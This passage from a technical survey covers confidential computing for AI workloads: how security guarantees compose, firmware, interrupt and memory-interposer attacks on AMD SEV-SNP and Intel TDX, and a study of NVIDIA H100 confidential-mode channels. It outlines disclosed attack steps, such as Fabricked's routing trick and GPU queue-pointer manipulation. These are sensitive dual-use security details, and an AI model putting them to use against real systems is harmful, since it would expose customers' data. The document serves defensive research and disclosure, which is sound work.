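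### Two correct components that leak a secret

A small example shows condition 2 failing. Component A has a secret bit *s* and flips a fair coin to get a second bit, *k*. It publishes *c* = *s* XOR *k*, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Whatever *s* is, *c* is 1 half the time, so someone who sees only *c* learns nothing about *s*. A then sends *k* to component B over a link that A's specification assumes is private.

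B writes its unlabelled inputs to a public log, because its specification assumes that they are not secret. A's specification doesn't mention labels, so *k* arrives without one and B logs it. An observer who reads the published bit *c* and the logged bit *k* can always recover the secret *s*, because *c* XOR *k* = *s* XOR *k* XOR *k* = *s*. For example, if *c* is 1 and *k* is 0, then *s* is 1.

| | Component A | Component B |
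|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Nobody outside learns *k* | No unlabelled input is secret |
| Guarantees | Outsiders learn nothing about *s* | No labelled input appears in the log |
| Is the assumption met? | No, B's guarantee covers only labelled inputs | No, A does not promise to label *k* |

Testing A and B separately would not find this leak. A's published bit and the bit in B's log each look random and carry no information about *s* alone, but together they determine it. Encrypting the link would not help, because the leak happens after *k* has arrived. "Private" can mean that nobody can tap the link or that the recipient keeps what it receives confidential, and A needs both.

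A sends to B and receives nothing back, so the system has no feedback. McLean's results for cascades still don't guarantee its security, because they assume that both components classify the same channels as high. A passes the noninterference test only if *k* is high, since otherwise its low outputs together reveal *s*. B passes only if *k* is low, since otherwise it copies a high input to a low output. Once someone notices this mismatch, it is easy to fix by having A label *k* as secret or having B treat unlabelled inputs as secret.

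### Universal composability

Cryptographers have tried to make a component's security independent of its surroundings by requiring more of each component. In *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001), the designer describes an ideal service run by an imaginary party that everyone can trust. An "environment", a program that chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and cooperates with the attacker, then compares the real protocol with this ideal. For every attack on the real protocol, there must be a simulator that interacts only with the ideal service and produces results that the environment can't tell from the real ones, except with negligible probability.

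By the composition theorem, a larger protocol that is secure when it uses the ideal service remains secure when the real protocol replaces that service. Canetti claims this even for a protocol used as a component of an arbitrary system. This guarantee is much stronger than the one the assume-guarantee rule provides, since nobody has to list what each component assumes about its neighbours.

Component A from the example fails Canetti's test even before anyone connects it to a careless B. The ideal service here accepts *s*, gives the recipient a random *k* and reveals nothing else. The environment chooses *s*, reads *k* as the recipient's output and reads the published bit. In the real system, that bit always equals *s* XOR *k*. The simulator must generate the bit without knowing *s* or *k*, so its bit equals *s* XOR *k* only half the time, and the environment can distinguish the two systems.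 Under the test, the recipient may do anything with *k*, including publish it.

Shared keys violate the original theorem's assumption that separate runs of a protocol have separate internal states and make independent random choices. Canetti and Rabin, in *Universal Composition with Joint State*, observe that real systems often run many instances over one public-key infrastructure or one common reference string (a random string that all parties use), and that no composition theorem known at the time applied to them. For example, if two sessions use the same signing key, an attacker may be able to take a signature from one session and present it in the other.

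Applied literally, the original theorem would require new signing keys for every session, which *Joint state composition theorems for public-key encryption and digital signature functionalities* (2020) calls impractical. Joint-state theorems allow sessions to share a key if the sessions are kept separate, for instance by including a session identifier in every signed message. Programs outside the protocol may also use the same setup. Earlier work handled that case by extending Canetti's framework, but *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines* (2020) shows how to handle it without extending the framework.

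Sharing is therefore manageable in theory if the analysis includes it. A processor may sign attestation evidence for many confidential VMs with the same key, and a proof based on a fresh key for each session would miss an attack that moves evidence from one session to another. The theorem's guarantee also covers only what the ideal service protects, so if the designer's description of that service leaves out timing or message lengths, the proof does not cover leaks through them.

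### Four kinds of interface flaw

*Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) says that security frequently fails because a lower layer's behaviour does not satisfy the assumptions of the layer above. It lists guarantees for whole systems, rather than individual components, among the open research problems. For an AI deployment, it is useful to divide these mismatches into four kinds, according to what the integrator should have checked. This working classification is not standard, and a single attack can involve several kinds.

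| Kind of flaw | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet assumption | A component relies on behaviour that nothing else in the system provides | B logs *k*, which A needs B to keep secret |
| Missing binding of identity | A component accepts a genuine message or proof without checking which device, session or program it belongs to | A client accepts valid evidence from a machine other than the one it is talking to |
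| Unprotected metadata or state | The design protects the content but not the labels, order, lengths or settings that go with it | An attacker replays an encrypted message that has no sequence number |
| Mismatched threat models | One component excludes an attacker whom another component promises to resist | A service that promises to resist physical attacks keeps its key in a part that does not |

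An assumption can also be true at one time and false later. Abate, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues (2018), in *When Good Components Go Bad*, describe a program in which one component is safe only if another has called its setup routine first. The caller does this at startup, then reads an outside request that may contain an attack that takes over the caller. Setup is complete by then, so the attacker cannot exploit its absence, but the attacker can make the caller pass on requests that no user sent. The caller's guarantees last only until the takeover, so an integrator has to check which of the other components' assumptions still hold afterward.

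Mismatched threat models are hard to fix by adding more isolation. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model service in which the user wants to stop the serving software from leaking prompts, while the model owner wants to hide the weights from the user and the cloud provider. If each party's software runs in its own TEE, outsiders can't read either one, but nothing restricts what one TEE does with data it receives from the other. Isolation tools that work inside a confidential VM could help, but they target different attackers and platforms. Two of them, Veil and Verismo, are hard to combine because they need the same privilege level on AMD processors.

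Ghosn and colleagues propose a single small monitor that controls all access to memory, processor cores and devices, and that can attest to the whole configuration. Their prototype ran a confidential language model service 2% slower than ordinary Linux. However, the design assumes the hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks such as reading the machine's memory chips, so a customer concerned about an operator with physical access would still need memory encryption from another component.

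## Where the protected processor depends on firmware, memory and the hypervisor

A confidential VM's protection depends on parts that Intel and AMD do not control. The motherboard maker supplies the boot firmware that sets up the machine, and large cloud companies often have their own motherboards. Other manufacturers build the memory modules, and the cloud company's hypervisor controls when the VM runs and which interrupts reach it. Intel and AMD both class the boot firmware and the hypervisor as untrusted, so the processor has to check anything it needs from them. Researchers have broken confidential VMs through the firmware, the memory and the hypervisor, in each case because a trusted part of the system relied on behaviour that nobody had guaranteed.

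### Fabricked: writes that never reach memory

A modern AMD server processor consists of several small chips in one package. A network called Infinity Fabric connects them and sends each memory request either to main memory or to a device such as a USB controller. The right routing depends on the motherboard and the devices attached to it, so AMD lets the boot firmware configure part of it. Nobody verifies a signature on this firmware. Instead, AMD relies on its secure processor to check the configuration before turning on SEV-SNP.

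Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, showed that this check was incomplete. They attacked the reverse map table, a table in main memory that records who owns each 4 KiB page. The hardware consults it to stop the hypervisor from tampering with a confidential VM's pages, so the secure processor has to fill it in correctly before any VM starts. The attack prevents this in five steps:

1. The secure processor starts first and sets the routing rules for main memory, which the boot firmware cannot change. It then starts a main core, which runs the firmware.
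2. The firmware sets the routing rules for devices. It should then make two calls to the secure processor, one to lock the rules and one to report that booting is complete. Malicious firmware skips both. (When the researchers skipped only the lock, the machine restarted.)
3. The device rules are still writable when the host operating system starts. The hypervisor changes one to cover the addresses of the reverse map table, with a destination where no device responds.
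4. The hypervisor asks the secure processor to turn on SEV-SNP, and the secure processor writes the table's initial entries. For requests from the secure processor, the fabric applies device rules before memory rules, so it misroutes these writes and discards them.
5. The secure processor reports success anyway. The hypervisor restores the routing, and the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand.

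The table also contains the entries that protect the table itself. A hypervisor that set those entries can keep write access to the table and later change the owner of any page.

The researchers used this access to switch a running VM into debug mode, in which the secure processor decrypts the VM's memory for the hypervisor on request. The debug setting is in an encrypted record, so the attacker can only overwrite the ciphertext, and each attempt has a 50% chance of producing the right bit when decrypted. Over 1,006 experiments, the switch took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM could not detect the failed attempts. By then, the customer has usually checked the attestation report, which correctly showed that debug mode was off.

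Schlüter and colleagues also forged attestation. The hypervisor started an approved VM, saved its measurement, then started an altered VM and replaced that VM's measurement with the saved one. The secure processor then signed a report for the altered VM that matched the approved software. They report a 100% success rate for this attack.

The researchers tested only one processor, a 16-core EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for older ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) says the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, affects "some Zen 5-based products", but it lists patches for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to Zen 3. AMD released the patches between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026. It rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10. That score counts a loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality,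 although the researchers' attack lets the hypervisor read a VM's memory in plaintext.

The secure processor relied on the firmware to lock the device rules, without checking that it had. AMD's own threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so nothing guaranteed the lock. The secure processor did check that the table was in main memory and outside any device range, but the attacker could change the routing after the check. Schlüter and colleagues recommend that the secure processor verify or set the lock itself, then rebuild its map of memory. They could not determine why the fabric gives device rules priority for the secure processor's requests. This may be a hardware bug or intended behaviour, and AMD mentions only the missing lock check in its bulletin.

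Later attacks suggest that the problem is wider than one missing check. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed the addresses of internal devices, such as the power management unit, to make the secure processor write values that the attacker controlled. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a setting that lets the hypervisor separate the secure processor from the main cores' caches, so that the secure processor reads stale data from memory. *Mior* (September 2026) showed how to redirect the secure processor's reads as well as its writes to a device that the attacker controls. The machine then passes the initialisation checks, presumably because the device can return the expected values.

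AMD's patches for Fabricked raise a version number that appears in attestation reports, so a customer can refuse to use an unpatched machine. This check works only if attackers cannot sign reports themselves. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the attestation keys on EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors. AMD derives each signing key from a chip secret and the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed could presumably sign reports for a version that the machine isn't running.

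It is unclear whether Intel TDX has a similar flaw. Intel uses its own signed code to check the firmware's configuration, but Schlüter and colleagues could not analyse that code because it is proprietary and undocumented. Even Google, in its joint review of TDX with Intel, did not have the source code of MCHECK, one of the components that perform these checks. The lack of a published attack like Fabricked on TDX is therefore only weak evidence that TDX is safe from such attacks.

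### Interrupts from a hostile hypervisor

An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and handle an event, such as the arrival of a network packet. The hypervisor manages the devices, so it must be able to send interrupts to the VM. In 2024, Schlüter and colleagues published two attacks, Heckler and WeSee, in which the hypervisor sends interrupts that the VM's operating system does not expect.

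*Heckler* used the interrupt number that old 32-bit programs use for Linux system calls. If the hypervisor sends it at the right moment, the kernel treats it as a system call from the running program and changes one of the program's registers. This can turn a failed login into a successful one. *WeSee* (2024) used an exception that AMD's hardware raises when an instruction in the VM requires action by the hypervisor. The guest's handler responds by exchanging data with the hypervisor, so a false exception can make it leak secrets or accept harmful values.

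In both cases, the guest kernel treated these signals as coming from its own programs or from the hardware. That was reasonable in an ordinary VM, where the hypervisor already has full control and faking them would add nothing. Linux developers responded by disabling the old 32-bit entry point by default in confidential VMs and making the exception handler check that the interrupted instruction matches the reason given for the exception. These fixes are in the guest operating system, so updating the processor's firmware does not protect a customer who still runs an old guest image.

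StackWarp, which researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany disclosed in January 2026, has to be fixed in the processor instead. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes an undocumented control bit that the hypervisor can set. An attacker who runs a program on the same physical core as the VM can then shift the VM's stack pointer, which programs use to find their local data and the place to continue after a function ends. The VM is designed on the assumption that only its own instructions change this pointer. The researchers recovered an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, and the researchers also advise turning off hyperthreading for VMs that need high integrity.

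### What memory encryption leaves out

Intel and AMD encrypt memory with AES in a mode that combines each block of data with its address. In simplified form:

C = E(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

P is the plaintext block, a is its address, T(a) is a value derived from that address, E is AES encryption with the VM's key and C is the resulting ciphertext. Encryption is deterministic because the formula contains no counter or random number, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

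An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see when a value recurs. If a memory location only ever contains "yes" or "no", it has only two ciphertexts, and the observer needs to learn just once which is which. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used visible ciphertext to extract neural network weights and user inputs from AI services. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's newer processors, stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext but does not stop someone with a probe on the memory bus.

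The encryption also lacks freshness, a guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written there. An attacker can restore old ciphertext at its original address, and it will decrypt correctly. For example, the attacker could restore an old version of a page table that still gave them access. An authentication tag on each block is not enough, because the attacker can restore the old tag along with the old data.

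The processor needs a record of the latest versions of the memory contents, and an attacker must not be able to roll that record back. The original SGX kept this record in a tree of counters with its root inside the processor. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) say Intel and AMD left freshness checks out of their current designs so they could protect more memory. Wilke, who worked on several attacks on these designs, argues in a doctoral thesis that deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness protection has several shortcomings.

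### Four attacks through the memory modules

Each memory module has a small chip that tells the processor how large the module is. BadRAM (2024) changed this information so that a module appeared larger than it was. The extra addresses led to memory already in use, so some locations had two addresses. The reverse map table protects memory by address, so the hypervisor could reach a confidential VM's data through the second, unprotected address. BadRAM could also forge attestation.

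*Rogue Memory*, the researchers' account, recommends treating the memory module's information as untrusted and checking for duplicate addresses at boot. Intel already made this check for TDX, and AMD added a similar one. The server maker MiTAC Computing dates AMD's bulletin on the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, to 9 December 2024.

An attacker with administrator rights can sometimes overwrite a memory module's configuration chip with just a script, without opening the machine. *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (Help Net Security, August 2026) reported that several vendors sell consumer modules that allow this. The researchers used the attack against Windows 11, not confidential VMs, and a server that checks for duplicate addresses at boot should detect the change.

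A check for duplicate memory addresses at boot does not help if the duplicates appear later. Battering RAM (2025) used an interposer between the processor and the memory module. The interposer behaves normally during the check and creates duplicate addresses afterwards. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts the interposer's cost at less than 50 euros. The device works only with DDR4, the older generation of server memory.

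TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, targets the newer DDR5 memory. It uses a passive interposer, which records encrypted traffic without changing it, and exploits the deterministic encryption. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. According to coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the host's operating system. The abstract of *TEE.fail* reports that the researchers extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and from SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding. In some cases, these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers would consider trustworthy.

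Stealing an attestation key is worse than stealing one VM's data because the thief can sign evidence for software that runs outside any TEE, and can even use the key to pass GPU attestation. A verifier that checks only the signature and the version numbers will accept this evidence because the signature is genuine. The attacker could take the key from a machine they bought, so guards at the customer's data centre do not prevent this kind of forgery.

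DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built from parts that cost $159, not counting assembly or development. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker can do the rest from software. It makes the memory module discard a chosen write and suppresses the error signal, so the processor later reads the old data as if it were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that this is the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

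The most serious results are on Intel TDX. Its trusted module maintains the page tables that translate a confidential VM's addresses into physical ones. When the module sets up a new table, it first writes empty entries. If DDRop discards those writes, the table keeps old ciphertext that the attacker prepared, which decrypts into entries the attacker chose. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

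They used it to switch a victim VM into debug mode, copy its memory in plaintext and then restore the original data. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success, as in Fabricked. They also gave a malicious VM the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the TDX module produced a valid attestation report for it. Intel's stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, would block the attack on the victim VM but not the forged measurement, because the attacker's VM uses its own key. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

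| Attack | What the attacker does | Unmet assumption | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Makes a module report a false size | Each memory location has only one address | Check at boot |
| Battering RAM | Creates duplicate addresses after boot | Addresses that are correct at boot stay correct | Would need redesigned memory encryption |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted memory traffic | Ciphertext on the bus reveals nothing useful | None planned by AMD |
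| DDRop | Makes chosen writes disappear | A write that causes no error has reached memory | No simple software patch |

DDRop and Fabricked both drop the writes that should initialise a protected table. AMD's patch for Fabricked protects only the routing inside the processor package, so it does not help if a write is lost on the way to the memory module.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel reply that these interposer attacks fall outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change the company's earlier position. In response to Battering RAM and a similar DDR4 attack, Intel had said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality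 and no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access. SC Media reports that both companies gave the same reply to DDRop.

This position is consistent with AMD's published threat model, and freshness checks for a whole server's memory would add high overhead. But confidential computing is sold as protection from the cloud provider, which owns the building and employs the technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that DDRop needs only brief, one-time physical access, which an attacker could get through insiders, tampering during delivery or government compulsion.

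Some vendor statements to customers also conflict with this position. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection from simple physical attacks, "such as memory probing, DIMM swapping" (a DIMM is a memory module), among the security objectives of TDX. Intel could argue that reading out a memory module is simple and recording live traffic is not, but a customer could hardly infer that distinction from "memory probing". TEE.fail also contradicts Nertney's claim, in NVIDIA's white paper, that such an interposer should yield no usable data.

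Companies that build on the hardware tend to make even broader promises than the chipmakers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on TEE.fail, says the chipmakers do not make their exclusions prominent. It also counts more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances it considers confusing, misleading or false. This is one journalist's judgement, but Cohere's promise that the cloud provider cannot see customers' data has the same weakness, because it does not distinguish between access by the provider's software and physical access by a technician with an interposer.

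AMD has also fixed flaws that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access, but AMD released patches for it as an additional layer of defence. Whether AMD fixes a physical attack therefore seems to depend partly on whether firmware can fix it. Firmware could add a check for BadRAM, but it cannot easily add freshness to the memory encryption.

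A hospital that wants protection from the provider's staff as well as the provider's software would need further measures, such as restricting who may open the servers and inspecting the memory modules. The hospital's verifier could guard against stolen attestation keys by accepting evidence only from specific processors known to be in a secured building. Meta says WhatsApp has additional protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but it does not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware it uses.

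## The link between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU

Even a confidential VM that withstands every attack on its processor and memory must send data to the GPU over a PCIe link in the operator's machine. An attacker with access to that machine can record or change the traffic. The separate protections of the VM and the GPU don't cover the link, so the data's safety in transit depends on the channel they set up together.

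The GPU can't read the VM's private memory directly. Devices use direct memory access (DMA), which means that they read and write memory without involving the processor's cores. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that if the hardware checked only accesses by the cores, the hypervisor could get around the check by programming a device to read private pages. AMD therefore applies the reverse map table to devices as well and blocks them from private pages. This also blocks a GPU that the customer wants to use, so the driver needs the staging buffer.

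Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented their study of this channel at the MLSys conference in 2026. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the channel works, and most of the GPU's firmware is closed, so their account of what happens inside the GPU is partly inference. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed through them, replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a version that logged its calls, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

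### Starting the GPU

The H100 has several small processors that manage and protect the GPU, separate from the ones that run the model. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which starts next. The GSP manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver. The SEC2 processor verifies signed commands and erases memory. Copy engines move data in and out of the GPU, encrypting or decrypting it on the way.

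The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so it starts out in ordinary memory where the host can alter it. The startup sequence has to catch any such change:

1. The Foundation Security Processor verifies and starts its own firmware. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller verifies this firmware too.
2. The driver in the confidential VM puts the GSP firmware in unprotected memory. It sends the Foundation Security Processor the address, with the hashes, public keys and signatures.
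3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part of the firmware, verifies NVIDIA's signature and runs it.
4. That first part copies the rest into GPU memory, verifies it and starts the GSP.

In steps 3 and 4, the GPU copies the firmware before verifying it. If it verified the firmware in shared memory and copied it afterwards, the host could swap it in between. The Fabricked attack exploited this kind of weakness in AMD's secure processor by changing the memory routing after the check.

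A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the firmware, but not which version is running. The GPU therefore signs an attestation report with 64 measurement records, and a verifier in the VM compares them with NVIDIA's reference values. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and run programs on it. The report does not show which processor the GPU is connected to.

NVIDIA's sources disagree about which processor produces the attestation report. A conference talk names the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the GPU's trusted boundary. That is fair for a customer, but an evaluator examining the attestation code would first have to find out where it runs.

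### From one shared secret to 44 keys

During startup, the driver and the GSP open a session under SPDM, a standard for authenticating devices and agreeing session keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and combines the other's value with its own secret. Both arrive at the same number, which an eavesdropper can't work out from the public values. An attacker in the middle could still run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, so the driver also needs proof that the public value it received came from a genuine GPU. SPDM's authentication provides this proof if the protocol is sound, a question researchers have analysed formally.

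The driver and the GPU then derive separate keys from the shared secret for different kinds of traffic. For the H100, the list adds up to 44:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Data and signatures for user programs (2), for drivers (2) and for erasing memory (2) | 6 |
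| Copy engines | 8 engines × 2 directions × user programs or drivers | 32 |

Separate keys stop an attacker from passing off a message from one path as valid on another, but not from resending it on the same path. To prevent that, the channel relies on initialization vectors (IVs), numbers that change with every message so that the same text never produces the same ciphertext twice. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the successor to NVIDIA's original white paper, explains that each side keeps its own count. The receiver ignores the IV that came with a message and uses the one it expects next. If an attacker resends message 7 when the receiver expects message 9, the receiver decrypts it with the wrong IV, finds that the authentication tag doesn't match, and rejects the message.

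This gives PCIe traffic the freshness that the processor's memory encryption lacks. It also requires the software to avoid using the same key and IV for two different messages, which would make AES-GCM vulnerable. Channels on the same copy engine share keys but keep separate counts, so those counts must never produce the same IV.

### The firewall around the GPU's registers

Outside confidential mode, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through address ranges that the GPU exposes over PCIe. Confidential mode blocks most of this access. NVIDIA calls the register protection the BAR0 decoupler, after the address range for those registers. It leaves some registers open for managing the GPU.

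Gu's group measured how much of the 16 MB range remains readable in confidential mode. Their program read the whole range 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first in normal mode and then in confidential mode.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

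The 99.78% figure makes the firewall look somewhat more effective than the test can show, because most addresses returned nothing useful in normal mode either. The number of fields that returned values is more informative. It fell from about 333,000 in normal mode to 1,042 in confidential mode, which is still a reduction of 99.7%.

NVIDIA does not document most registers, so it is unclear what the remaining 1,042 fields reveal. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the motherboard's management controller gets only anonymous information about the card's health in confidential mode, and that NVIDIA disables the hardware debugging port. The open registers may be similarly harmless, but the scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones a hostile host could write to. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they need to be accessible.

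The firewall also keeps the host out of the protected region of GPU memory, and the GPU's compute engines cannot access anything outside that region. NVIDIA used a similar rule in an older feature for protecting Hollywood films, which its engineers describe in ACM Queue. In that feature, one part of the GPU reads decoded video from protected memory, and any attempted write by that part outside protected memory triggers a fault.

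### Six paths across the link

The study's test server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs. Its software did not support confidential mode with more than one GPU, so the researchers assigned one GPU to one confidential VM. They tested two VMs, one running Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4 with NVIDIA driver 550 and the other Ubuntu 22.04 with driver 570.

They found six paths by which data crosses between the VM and the GPU. They rated each path's confidentiality and integrity as a confirmed problem, a potential problem with low risk, no problem observed, or impossible to assess because the software is closed.

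| Path | What it does | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Lets the driver manage the GPU | Confirmed leak | Potential problem |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Lets the driver read and write GPU memory | Potential leak through timing | No problem observed |
| Memory faults | Reports invalid memory accesses to the driver | Potential leak | No problem observed |
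| Unified virtual memory | Gives the VM and GPU one address space | Confirmed leak | Potential problem |
| Memory scrubbing | Erases GPU memory that a program has freed | Confirmed leak | Potential problem |
| CUDA | Transfers user data and starts computations | Unknown | Unknown |

The confirmed leaks expose control information around the data: where the queues are, how far each side has read, and which operations the GPU has finished. None of them exposes a prompt or a model weight.

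### Worked example: commands to the GSP

The driver manages the GPU by remote procedure call (RPC). It sends a command, and the GSP carries it out and replies. Both sides use a shared area of memory that the host can read and write. This area contains a command queue, a reply queue, and a table of addresses showing where everything is.

To send a command, the driver encrypts it in private memory and adds a plaintext header with a sequence number, an authentication tag and a checksum. It then copies the encrypted command and header into the command queue. The GSP verifies the message, decrypts it and executes the command. NVIDIA's developer kit lists 1,588 command types, and the encryption hides which one the driver sent.

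A hostile host can still follow the exchange. The address table has 129 entries: its own address, the addresses of one queue header and 63 queue elements for commands, and the same again for replies. Gu and colleagues point out in their conference slides that, because of the first entry, an attacker can find the table by scanning memory for a location that contains its own address. The table also gives the addresses of the queue headers, which hold the read and write pointers in plaintext. These show which element the receiver will read next and where the sender will write next. The researchers confirmed this by printing the memory from the hypervisor. An attacker who watches the pointers learns when the driver sends commands and how quickly the GPU handles them.

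The host can also change the pointers. Suppose elements 12, 13 and 14 each hold a command, and the GSP has executed the first two. If the host moves the read pointer back to 12, the GSP may fetch the command in element 12 again. If the host moves the pointer forward to 15, the GSP may skip the command in element 14. According to Gu and colleagues, an attacker could repeat, reorder or drop calls this way without breaking the encryption, which may partly undermine the integrity of what the GPU executes.

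They have good reason to rate this as only a potential problem. If the GSP checks IVs as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, it will reject command 12 the second time, because it expects the IV for command 14. It would also reject a command that arrives out of order. The attacker would then mostly cause errors and stalls, which count as denial of service and fall outside the threat model. A dropped command is harder to detect, because the gap in the count appears only when a later command arrives. A convincing demonstration of an attack would have to show that the GSP accepted a manipulated sequence and that this harmed the customer's data.

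The RPC path has an interface flaw because its queue metadata is unprotected. The encryption is correct and the queue works as designed, so separate tests of the two could both pass. But the queue was designed when the driver and the GPU could trust the memory between them. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queues' metadata as well as the commands.

### The other paths

A host might be able to tell large memory transfers through the GSP from small ones by timing the calls. The researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one VM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time because RPC overhead dominated, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. NVIDIA could hide the difference by making all calls take equally long or by adding random delays.

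The fault reports leak less. The GSP encrypts each report but publishes a counter that shows when a new one has arrived. Memory faults are rare, so an observer learns little from the counter.

Unified virtual memory uses SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of protected channels. The setup commands are signed but not encrypted, since they contain no secrets. Their queue pointers are unprotected, so an attacker could point SEC2 at a different set of commands. SEC2 would reject commands the attacker had written, because they would lack a valid signature. An earlier version of the paper classed this attack as denial of service and so out of scope. The MLSys version counts the exposed fields as a leak and the redirection as a partial loss of integrity. Both versions describe the same mechanism, so how serious the attack looks depends on what one expects the design to protect.

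SEC2 also handles scrubbing, the erasing of GPU memory, and it can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The driver's scrubbing commands are signed, so the host can read them but cannot alter them undetected. SEC2's completion signals are unprotected, and a forged one might lead the driver to reuse memory that the GPU has not yet erased. This would be most dangerous if another customer could read the leftover data, but SEC2 can also wipe GPU memory during a reset, before the memory becomes visible to the host.

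The CUDA path matters most to an AI customer because it carries the prompts, the model's weights and the programs that process them. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running general computations on GPUs, and the relevant part of its driver is closed-source. Gu's group saw that part fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call OpenSSL's encryption functions, so prompts and weights probably cross the link encrypted. The evidence is weaker for the smaller items that accompany each computation, such as its arguments, launch settings and queue pointers, and the group could only suggest how a secure design might handle them. NVIDIA may well protect these items, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

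### NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publication. No public reply turned up, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA accepts the ratings or plans changes. Newer drivers contain two keys reserved for scrubbing, one of which was still unused when the researchers looked. The researchers speculate that NVIDIA will eventually use it to encrypt the scrubbing commands, but they don't say that NVIDIA added the keys because of their report.

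NVIDIA's general claims are stronger than the study supports. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that "any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted". The RPC commands are encrypted, but the headers and pointers that go with them are not, and neither are SEC2's completion signals. Gu's group write more accurately in their slides that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

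The results are also specific to the versions tested. NVIDIA has since released driver 590, and a customer who runs it can't assume that every leak is still there, or that NVIDIA has fixed any of them.

### Giving the GPU direct access

Staging buffers also slow the service down because software has to encrypt and copy everything that crosses the link. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured this on two Blackwell systems with Intel TDX. On NVIDIA's B300, a matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, but serving a language model lost 13 to 27% of its throughput. They attribute the loss mainly to the link between the VM and the GPU. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, but their result is unfavorable to the technology.

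The planned replacement, often called trusted I/O, lets an approved device read and write a VM's private memory directly. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Both combine three standards. SPDM authenticates the device, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, and the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential VM. A GPU would join as follows:

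1. A trusted component on the processor side contacts a security manager inside the GPU over SPDM. It obtains the GPU's identity and firmware measurements.
2. That component checks them against its policy and passes the evidence to the confidential VM.
3. The VM makes the final decision. If it accepts the GPU, the GPU becomes part of the VM's trusted computing base.
4. The hardware that controls device access then lets the GPU reach the VM's private memory. Intel's TDX module manages the necessary address translations, and trusted packets carry a special bit. AMD keeps a protected table of each device's security attributes.

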